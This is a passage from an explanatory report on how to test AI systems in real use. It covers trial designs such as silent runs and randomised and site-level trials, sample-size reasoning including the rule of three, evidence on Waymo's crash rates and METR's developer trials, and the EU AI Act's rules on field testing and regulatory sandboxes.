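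The trial took years because its main outcome, interval cancer, is rare and takes time to appear. Only 175 cases occurred among nearly 106,000 women, and the researchers had to follow the women for two years after screening to count them. Lund University says follow-up was complete by December 2025, and the final results came out the next month. The protocol provided for earlier analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, on 80,033 women, which mainly checked that AI support had not reduced detection. That analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

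MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, but the software changed in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This is reassuring, but a programme that buys version 2.1 is still relying on a trial of version 1.7.

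In a trial like this, women in the AI group risk a missed cancer, since many of their mammograms get one human reader instead of two. Women in the control group risk missing out on better screening. Neither group notices any difference at the appointment, which makes it easy to keep both in the trial. This is harder when participants use the AI system themselves, because they notice the difference immediately.

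### When people refuse to work without the tool

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the developer trial that Becker and colleagues report. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for each task, so each developer worked under both conditions. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by splitting one job into several.

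The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Screen recordings showed that few developers had cheated. The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their large, mature projects extremely well. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and found that AI made them about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The two trials studied different work, so their results don't contradict each other.

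METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers did not want to give up AI on half their work, and METR (2026) reports that more of them declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

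Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. With AI, five still take an hour and five take half an hour, so AI saves 25% of the total time. Now suppose the developer submits all five tasks that AI doesn't speed up but only one that it does, for fear of having to do the others without AI. Among the six submitted tasks, AI saves 30 minutes out of six hours, or about 8%. Random assignment still gives a correct estimate for those six tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's normal work.

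In METR's raw data, AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis supports the view that the raw figures understate the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, which are the kind they were most tempted to withhold from the experiment, against 6% across the whole sample.

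METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

None of the alternatives avoids the problem entirely. Paying more for a short, intensive trial might persuade people to work both with and without AI. Giving everyone a fixed task stops them from choosing what to submit, but makes the work less realistic. If METR assigned each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, nobody could withhold individual tasks, but even more people would refuse to join. Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. Respondents to a later METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers' estimates had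 been in 2025. An organiser who wants a clean comparison should run it before people come to depend on the tool.

### Randomising sites or start dates

Some systems can't be given to one person and withheld from the next. A doctor who has learned from an AI tool what to look for may also use that knowledge with patients in the control group. The organiser can then randomise whole clinics, schools or offices. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* recommends this for AI that supports the work of a group. Everyone at the chosen sites is exposed to the system, often without being able to consent individually. The effective size of the trial also depends heavily on the number of sites.

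*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial that randomised 120 primary care teams. Teams given AI readings of heart traces diagnosed a weak heartbeat (low ejection fraction) in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for teams providing usual care.

A larger British trial randomised 205 general practices, and those with AI-enabled stethoscopes did not detect more heart failure than the others. The protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, named two main outcomes in advance: the rate of newly recorded heart failure, and how often doctors diagnosed it through a hospital admission rather than in the community.

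NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients they examined with the device, which is a much more impressive number. But the doctors chose whom to examine, and they probably picked people they were already worried about. Only the comparison between practices was randomized. It measured what happens when a health service hands out the device, including that some practices used it less over time because it added extra steps and did not fit well with their record systems. A buyer can't learn from the trial what would happen if every practice used the device consistently.

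When every site is going to get the system, the organiser can randomise the order in which they start and use the sites still waiting as the comparator. Managers may accept this more readily because no site is permanently left out, and it fits a gradual roll-out. However, the comparison ends when the last site starts, so this design suits outcomes that appear within weeks and would have been a poor way to count interval cancers. The analysis must also account for changes over time, because most of the data with the system comes from later months.

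If everyone already has access, the British guidance suggests randomising encouragement, such as training or reminders. Nobody has to give up access, which would avoid METR's problem with refusals. But the organiser learns only about people who change their behaviour when encouraged, which would exclude developers who already use AI for everything.

### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest design compares results before and after the system is introduced. It exposes everyone at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the system.

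The silent run in London shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The run lasted about six weeks, and the radiologists never saw the AI's outputs. Even so, between the first and second periods, the human first reader's recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at one service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the other. Chance may explain much of these changes. If the services had switched the system on between the two periods, such a comparison would have attributed both to the AI.

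Timing can add its own bias. Managers often buy a system when things are going unusually badly, and results would then tend to improve even if the system did nothing. A useful system can also appear to get worse. If it predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff prevent the deterioration, the records will show a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which this feedback made successful models appear to be failing.

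A before-and-after comparison is adequate for a large and immediate effect, such as a queue that doubles on the day the system starts. For smaller or slower effects, the organiser should compare the change at the sites that got the system with the change at similar sites that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the system, which is easier to believe if they did so for several years beforehand.

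### Matching the question to the design

The British guidance advises evaluators to consider randomised designs first and to rule them out only if they are infeasible or inappropriate. This advice applies to questions about a system's effects. An organiser who doesn't yet know whether the system can read the local files should start with a silent run.

| What the organiser wants to know | Design | What has to be true for it to work |
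|---|---|---|
| Does the system run on our data, and how often is it wrong? | Silent run | Someone can find out the right answer without acting on the output |
| Do staff understand the outputs and catch the bad ones? | Pilot with human approval | Reviewers have the time and authority to disagree |
| Does using it improve outcomes for each person or task? | Individually randomised trial | Participants accept either condition, and one case doesn't affect another |
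| Does giving it to a team or site improve outcomes? | Trial randomised by site | There are enough sites, and they use the system |
| Does it help, if every site will soon have it? | Randomised start dates | The outcome appears before the last site starts |
| Does more use help, if everyone already has it? | Randomised encouragement | The encouragement changes how much people use it |
| What changed after a launch that nobody randomised? | Before-and-after, with comparison sites | Good records exist from before the launch |

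## How many cases a test needs

Once an organiser has chosen a design, the next decision is how many cases to include.

### The rule of three

A system that harms nobody in *n* test cases may still have a true rate of harm above zero, because a dangerous system can pass a short test by luck. If the system causes harm at rate *p*, and harm in one case doesn't change the chance of harm in another, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

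The limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The Boston study's 100 conversations without an intervention rule out only a rate above about 3%.

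A test that requires a perfect record will also fail many good systems. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without harm. The organiser can allow a few harms and compensate with more cases. This table shows what it takes to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000:

| Harms allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 5,000 |
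|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 46% | 93% |

The organiser has to choose a row before the test starts. Someone who plans for 3,000 cases, sees a harm and then extends the test to 4,700 has given the system two chances to pass.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

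If a self-driving fleet's true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since driven about as far as the easiest version requires, largely by carrying passengers. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but those miles included a fatal crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing someone in a car that then bumped an empty Waymo. The Waymo was standing still, but the crash counts because Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault. With one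 death, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, so even a record of zero could easily be partly luck. For crashes causing any injury, Waymo reports 82% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180 of these crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers on Waymo's benchmark, and luck can't explain a gap that large.

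This is why injuries can be compared much sooner than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, about a seventieth of the distance needed for deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's researchers had already estimated an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, and the estimate has barely changed since.

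Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely but do not prove that deaths have fallen, because deadly crashes may have different causes from minor ones. To get evidence about deaths, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful but has the usual weaknesses of a laboratory test.

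All these calculations treat the miles as repeated trials of the same thing. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), points out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's software changes constantly, and Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the pooled miles. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that recent miles dominate its total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. These points are true, but a bad update could still cause many crashes before it showed up in an average over 271 million miles.

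### Which human drivers?

The human injury crash rate is harder to measure than the robotaxi's. Waymo has to report even minor contact that injures someone, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo therefore takes police records from the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars visit most, and raises the injury figures to account for unreported crashes. This gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, compared with 0.67 for Waymo.

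In *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) filtered the robotaxi crashes instead of adjusting the human records. They read the crash descriptions and kept those that "a reasonable person" would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, they counted 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.49 for human drivers. That is 81% fewer, almost the same reduction as Waymo found, although their human rate is less than half of Waymo's. Each method treats robotaxis and human drivers consistently, but comparing Waymo's robotaxi rate of 0.67 with the institute's human rate of 1.49 would mix the two methods and give a reduction of only 55%.

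Another easy mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that in 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so the second number is the right comparison.

There is also disagreement about which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. Both benchmarks include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate way to compare robotaxis with actual human driving, but a low crash rate by that standard doesn't show that robotaxis drive as well as a careful person could. Drivers of newer cars are a tougher comparison because their cars have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026)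 describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for all drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars, so using newer cars as the comparison made little difference there.

A city that expects robotaxis to replace taxis would want to compare them with professional drivers. Researchers at Hunter College made this comparison for New York with Open Plans, the advocacy group that published *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*. They reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail and taxi fleet. Their Waymo figure rested on three crashes, one of them the Tesla collision in San Francisco. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anything from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times as high, so the comparison does not show whether Waymo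 is safer than the city's professional drivers. The researchers have also cited "data discrepancies" in the city's records of such crashes, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*.

Empty cars make all the injury figures harder to interpret. About half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis had nobody inside to be hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. So empty cars can't account for most of the difference in injuries.

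### Comparing two rates

An organiser running a randomised trial has to estimate two rates, and both are uncertain. Suppose radiologists find 74% of cancers at screening and the organiser wants to know whether an AI system raises this to 80%. The required number of cancers in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.74 and *p*₂ is 0.80. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false finding at 5% if the system makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The part in square brackets measures how much the two percentages vary by chance, and here it is 0.352. The squared difference is 0.0036. The answer is about 770 cancers per group.

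Because only 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, the organiser needs about 128,000 women in each group, or more than a quarter of a million in all. Smaller improvements take many more cases to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 74% to 77% would take about 3,200 cancers per group.

A trial the size of MASAI, with roughly 390 cancers per group, would have about an even chance of detecting the six-point rise. If it did detect a rise, it would tend to exaggerate the improvement, because only an observed difference of about six points or more would count as significant.

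Silent runs can be much smaller because the system and the radiologists read the same mammograms. Only the cancers on which they disagree affect the comparison. If 10% of all cancers are found only by the system and 4% only by the radiologists, about 300 cancers would give 80% power, compared with 1,540 across the two groups of the trial.

### Cases from the same clinic

The formula assumes independent cases, but patients at one clinic share staff, equipment and a neighbourhood. If the organiser randomises whole clinics, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per clinic and *r* is the correlation between cases at the same clinic. The correlation is 0 if those cases are no more alike than cases from different clinics, and 1 if all the cases at a clinic turn out the same way.

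Even a small correlation can nearly double the required sample. With 50 cases per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The cancer trial would then need about 1,525 cancers per group. At 50 cancers per clinic, that means 31 clinics and about 254,000 women in each group.

Each additional patient from the same clinic adds less information than the one before. At this correlation, 50 cases from one clinic carry as much information as about 25 independent cases, and 500 carry as much as about 46. However many patients a clinic enrols, they can't carry more information than 50 independent cases. Money for more cases is therefore usually better spent on adding clinics.

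The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. Three thousand conversations without a failure are much better evidence if they come from 3,000 people than if they come from the same 30, who will keep asking similar questions. Repeated laboratory trials can mislead in the same way, as with the 64 ChatGPT Health answers, which covered only four emergencies.

### Subgroups need their own numbers

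A test can be large enough overall but too small to show much about a particular group. Suppose a tenth of the women in the cancer trial have very dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see, and they have a tenth of the cancers. That leaves 77 cancers in each arm of the trial. The chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 80% among these women is about 14%, so "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that there was no rise. If the decision depends on the result for this group, the organiser needs 770 cancers per arm from these women alone, and should recruit more of them than their share of the population.

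Results from a small subgroup can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers across all four cities, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin rate came from only two crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human one to almost four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

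Sometimes a subgroup is missing altogether. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways without a human driver. The 82% reduction therefore doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars.

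Checking many subgroups raises the risk of a false positive. If a system makes no difference to anyone and the organiser checks ten separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. The organiser should name the important groups in the plan and treat any other differences as ideas for a later test. Checking the data repeatedly during a test also raises the risk of a false positive.

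### What a time limit allows

When a deadline limits the number of cases, the organiser must work out what those cases can show. Suppose a hospital can put 1,000 cases a month through a system for a year, the longest that EU law normally allows for a field test outside a sandbox. If none of the 12,000 cases results in harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 3/12,000, or 1 in 4,000. A single harm raises it to about 1 in 2,500. If the test lasts only six months and finds no harm, the limit is 1 in 2,000.

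Whether a rate of 1 in 4,000 is acceptable depends on the harm. At that rate, a hospital that used the system on 12,000 patients a year could expect three events annually. That may be tolerable if the events are delayed appointments, but it would be unacceptable if they were deaths. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without an event, or 25 years at that hospital's pace.

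Including more hospitals would shorten the wait. The organiser can also count a more common event that comes before the harm, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. If wrong doses occur in 1 case in 200, the year should produce about 60 of them, enough for a rough estimate of their rate. To estimate the injury rate from this, the organiser also has to know how often the pharmacist would miss a wrong dose. Even if the pharmacist caught all 60, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

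## Getting permission to test

After settling the design and the number of cases, an organiser may need a regulator's permission to start. In the EU, the main route for a high-risk system is *Article 60* of the AI Act. For example, a start-up that has built a tool to score job applications might want to try it at a logistics company that receives 500 applications a month for warehouse jobs and hires ten people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, so the start-up would have to follow Article 60.

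### Which tests need permission

The start-up doesn't need approval under the Act to run the tool on old applications, because that is a laboratory test. It needs approval once the tool processes applications as they arrive. It probably needs approval even for a silent run, because the legal definition of a field test depends on where the test takes place and has no exception for outputs that nobody uses.

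Calling the tool a "beta" makes no difference, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out.

Only a provider or prospective provider can use Article 60. The logistics company could not apply by itself to test the start-up's tool, but it could apply to test a tool it had built. An employer that buys a finished tool and tries it for three months is an ordinary deployer and does not need this approval, because Article 60 applies only before release.

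### The plan and the approval

The start-up first writes a testing plan, which describes the test's objectives, methodology, monitoring, organisation and conduct, as well as where it will happen, whom it will involve and how long it will last. An organiser who has already written down the decision, the main outcome, the comparator and the sample size has much of the plan. Here the plan might be to show recruiters the tool's scores for a random half of the vacancies, and to compare how many of the people hired for each half are still employed six months later.

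Article 60 also requires the Commission to set detailed rules, in an implementing act, on what a testing plan must contain. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have done so. Its priorities for 2026 included the rules for sandboxes, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. LexisNexis (2026) adds that an internal note "de-prioritised" some other measures, and that it was uncertain whether the Commission still meant to adopt them. For now, an organiser has to work from the Act's short definition of a plan and whatever the national authority asks for.

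The start-up submits the plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. This is the national regulator that checks whether products comply with the law. A test in three countries needs three approvals. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the start-up can treat the test as approved in countries whose law allows tacit approval. In other countries, it has to wait for explicit authorisation. It should check the national rule before setting a start date.

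Approval under Article 60 does not replace any other permission. The study still needs review by an ethics committee if EU or national law requires it, and data protection and discrimination law continue to apply.

The start-up must also register the test in an EU database. The entry includes a unique identification number, contact details for both companies, a short description of the tool and a summary of the plan. Under Article 71 of the Act, only the market surveillance authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the start-up agrees to make it public.

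### Conditions for running the test

The two companies have to sign an agreement that sets out their roles and responsibilities. Before they sign, the start-up must give the logistics company instructions for use and tell it everything about the test that is relevant to deciding whether to take part. For example, if the start-up knows that its tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history, it has to tell the logistics company.

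A start-up based outside the EU needs a legal representative in the EU. If it sends applicants' data to servers outside the EU, it needs the safeguards that EU law requires for such transfers. Applicants who take part must normally give informed consent, and the start-up must protect those who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.

Both companies must have the test supervised by suitably qualified people who have the "necessary capacity, training and authority". A recruiter with 200 applications to read by lunchtime doesn't have the capacity to supervise the test, and a recruiter who has to justify every disagreement with the tool to a manager may not have the authority.

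The hardest condition for a recruitment tool to meet is that people must be able to effectively reverse and disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter who reads every application can easily disregard a score, but reversing a decision is harder. If the tool rejects someone automatically and the company fills the vacancy, admitting the mistake later does not give the applicant the job. It is safest for the tool only to advise, and for a recruiter to check each rejection before it is sent. As in any pilot with human approval, the results will then show how the recruiters and the tool perform together.

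The test may last only as long as it needs to, and no more than six months. The start-up can extend it by up to six more months without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

During the test, the authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. The start-up must report serious incidents and notify the authority if it suspends or ends the test. It must also report the final outcomes, but Article 60 does not require it to publish them.

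The start-up is liable for any damage under existing EU and national law. Article 60 does not set up a compensation fund or require insurance, so an applicant who believes they were denied a job because of the tool would have to bring an ordinary legal claim.

### The dates that apply now

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. News outlets do not appear to have reported any test under it, but this is weak evidence that there have been none, because the rules have applied for only four months and the register is closed to the public.

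Many copies of the Act are out of date because the European Union's amending regulation, 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Older copies limit Article 60 to the uses in Annex III and do not contain Article 60a. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the additions in green and the deletions in red.

The amendment postponed most obligations for high-risk systems but not the rules on field tests. On a plain reading, the start-up needs an approved plan to test its tool at one company today, but it could sell the same tool to every private employer in Europe without meeting the high-risk requirements, which do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. If it lawfully sells even one copy before then, it can keep selling the same design afterwards until it makes a significant change. For the next year, therefore, a company has a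 legal incentive to skip the field test and release its product, though it would still have to obey discrimination and data protection law.

### Products, machines and vehicles

The amendment extended Article 60 to the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Their makers must still follow any testing rules in the legislation for those products.

Section B lists products such as cars, aircraft and trains, which for most purposes come under their own safety laws and not directly under the AI Act. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a factory robot with a high-risk AI system is now in the same group as a car.

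The new Article 60a, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act* reproduces in full, lets each member state decide whether to allow field tests of Section B products. A state that wants these tests must adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission before using it. The Commission had proposed written agreements between itself and interested states, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing*. The final version gives each state more control, so a carmaker may face different rules on either side of a border unless the two states adopt a joint framework.

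Article 60a requires the provider and the national authority to agree on a testing plan, so silence does not count as approval. Each framework must also include the conditions in points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4), which cover the legal representative, data transfers, the time limit, vulnerable people, the agreement with deployers, consent and oversight. The rules on inspections and liability also apply. But Article 60a omits point (c), registration in the EU database, and point (k), the requirement that people can reverse and disregard the system's outputs.

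The recital on Article 60a does not explain why point (k) is missing, but a moving car could hardly satisfy it. If the software fails to brake for a cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour, the car will travel about 21 metres before a safety driver who takes a second and a half to react can intervene. The driver can disregard the software's later decisions but cannot reverse its failure to brake. A strict reading of point (k) would therefore have ruled out many tests on public roads, particularly those with nobody at the wheel.

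Without point (k), member states have to find other ways to protect people. Their frameworks must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and qualified people must still oversee each test effectively. A state could turn these general duties into a maximum speed, a fixed route, a safety driver for the first months, and a requirement that the car can stop safely if it loses its connection. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments support this approach, since he asks organisers to contain risks and to compensate people for irreversible harm. The consent condition does little to protect the cyclist, who is a bystander, because it covers the passengers who enrol in the test.

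Article 60a may also allow states to relax existing safety rules. Tests must comply with the legislation that covers the product, but that legislation's requirements must not affect Article 60a "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". This seems to let a state set aside a vehicle rule that would make a test impossible, such as one that assumes a human driver, though it is unclear how far a state could go. A state with a framework must also ensure its authorities remove practical obstacles to testing, including those to using public infrastructure.

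### Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

The start-up could apply to a regulatory sandbox instead. Under Article 60, an authority approves the plan and may never visit the test. In a sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance during the work. The company can train and develop the system there as well as test it, and the system does not have to be high-risk. Participation is voluntary. Since the amendment, the sandbox plan must include any plan for a field test, so the company does not have to draw up two plans.

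If a company in a sandbox keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act, although it remains liable for damage. At the end, the company receives a report that it can use to help show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The length of a sandbox project depends on its complexity and scale, so Article 60's limit of six months, extendable by another six, does not apply.

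Most companies don't yet have this choice. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's researchers showing that only Spain had a working AI sandbox by August 2025. Five member states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Spanish sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. Every member state was supposed to have one running by August 2026, but the amendment moved the deadline to August 2027.

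The European Parliamentary Research Service, in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), warned that some authorities may have far more resources than others, and that companies might choose a less strict sandbox. The Commission is supposed to reduce such differences by adopting common rules, but it had not done so by April 2026. The draft rules would admit small firms for free and let authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, may also open an EU-wide sandbox for certain systems, including many built on a general-purpose model from the same provider.

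On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a recommendation about regulatory sandboxes, including those outside AI. It encourages states to set clear conditions on liability and confidentiality, and to have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) summarises it. The recommendation is not binding, so it will not by itself stop companies from looking for the easiest sandbox.

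Sandboxes are also meant to help regulators learn. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, authorities must report the lessons and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. The results of an Article 60 test go to one national authority, and that article doesn't require it to pass them on. If the start-up discovers that its tool marks down older applicants, the next company may have to discover the same problem for itself.

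### Driverless cars, medical devices and prescriptions

California grants permission in stages, with separate Department of Motor Vehicles permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment. To test without a driver, a company must, among other things, be able to pay $5 million in damages, maintain a communication link with the car, and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with it. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry passengers. The state can therefore stop a company at one stage without shutting down everything it does. Article 60 has no stages, although an authority could refuse a plan that doesn't begin with close supervision.

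Medical devices have the most developed rules, and AI software can count as a device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the sponsor of a clinical investigation applies to the national authority, and an ethics committee can block the study. For higher-risk devices, the sponsor must wait for explicit authorisation, which the authority should give within 45 days of accepting the application as complete, or 65 if it consults experts. Sponsors of lower-risk devices that do not enter the body can usually start as soon as the authority accepts the application as complete, unless the ethics committee objects. The regulation also requires a system for compensating people injured by the study. It sets no maximum length for a study, so researchers can follow patients for years.

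Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created by a 2024 statute, can negotiate agreements that relax state rules for one company for a limited time. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some of the riskiest, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

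By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a harmful error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, so the organiser has to keep checking for rarer faults, such as a missed interaction between two drugs, after the review period ends. Utah's agreement also relaxes rules that would otherwise require a licensed professional to approve the renewal, while an Article 60 approval gives no exemption from other laws.

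| Route | Who has to agree | If the authority doesn't answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 60 | National market surveillance authority | Approved after 30 days, if national law provides for tacit approval | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Article 60a | The member state, through a framework, and then its authority | No approval | Six months, plus up to six more |
| EU AI sandbox | The authority that runs the sandbox | No approval | Depends on the project |
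| California, driverless testing | Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission if the car carries passengers | No permit | Renewable permit |
| EU clinical investigation, higher-risk device | National authority, with an ethics committee able to block the study | No approval | No fixed limit |
| Utah | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | No agreement | Set in the agreement |

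### Objections to Article 60

Under tacit approval, an authority can let a risky test go ahead by failing to read the plan. This is a serious concern now because member states have been late in setting up their authorities, which was one of the European Union's reasons for postponing the high-risk obligations. The 30-day limit for tacit approval still took effect in August 2026.

The rule can be defended because its deadline prevents a slow authority from blocking every test, which could bankrupt a small company. The provider must meet the conditions even if nobody reads the plan, and the authority can inspect later. Similarly, American law lets a company begin a study of a significant-risk medical device 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency objects.

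These replies are only partly convincing. In the American case, an independent review board also has to approve the study. A recruitment test may not need any ethics review, so it could start before anyone outside the two companies has read the plan. An authority too busy to read the plan in 30 days is also unlikely to inspect the test in the following six months. Member states can solve this by requiring explicit authorisation, and would be wise to do so at least until their authorities have enough staff.

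Critics can also object to the secrecy of tests by police, immigration and border authorities. Providers register these tests in a non-public section of the EU database. Tests of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, go into national registers instead. The police may also test some systems without asking for consent, so the people affected may never learn about the test.

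There is good reason to conceal where a camera is or what triggers an alert, because publishing those details would help suspects avoid the system. But this usual defence of secrecy does not justify hiding the existence of every test. A public entry could name the force and give the dates, purpose and legal basis without making the system much easier to evade. The amended Act provides some outside control by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights request the documents from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. However, such a body first has to suspect that the documents exist. The same problem affects ordinary commercial tests to a lesser extent, because their entries are not public by default either.

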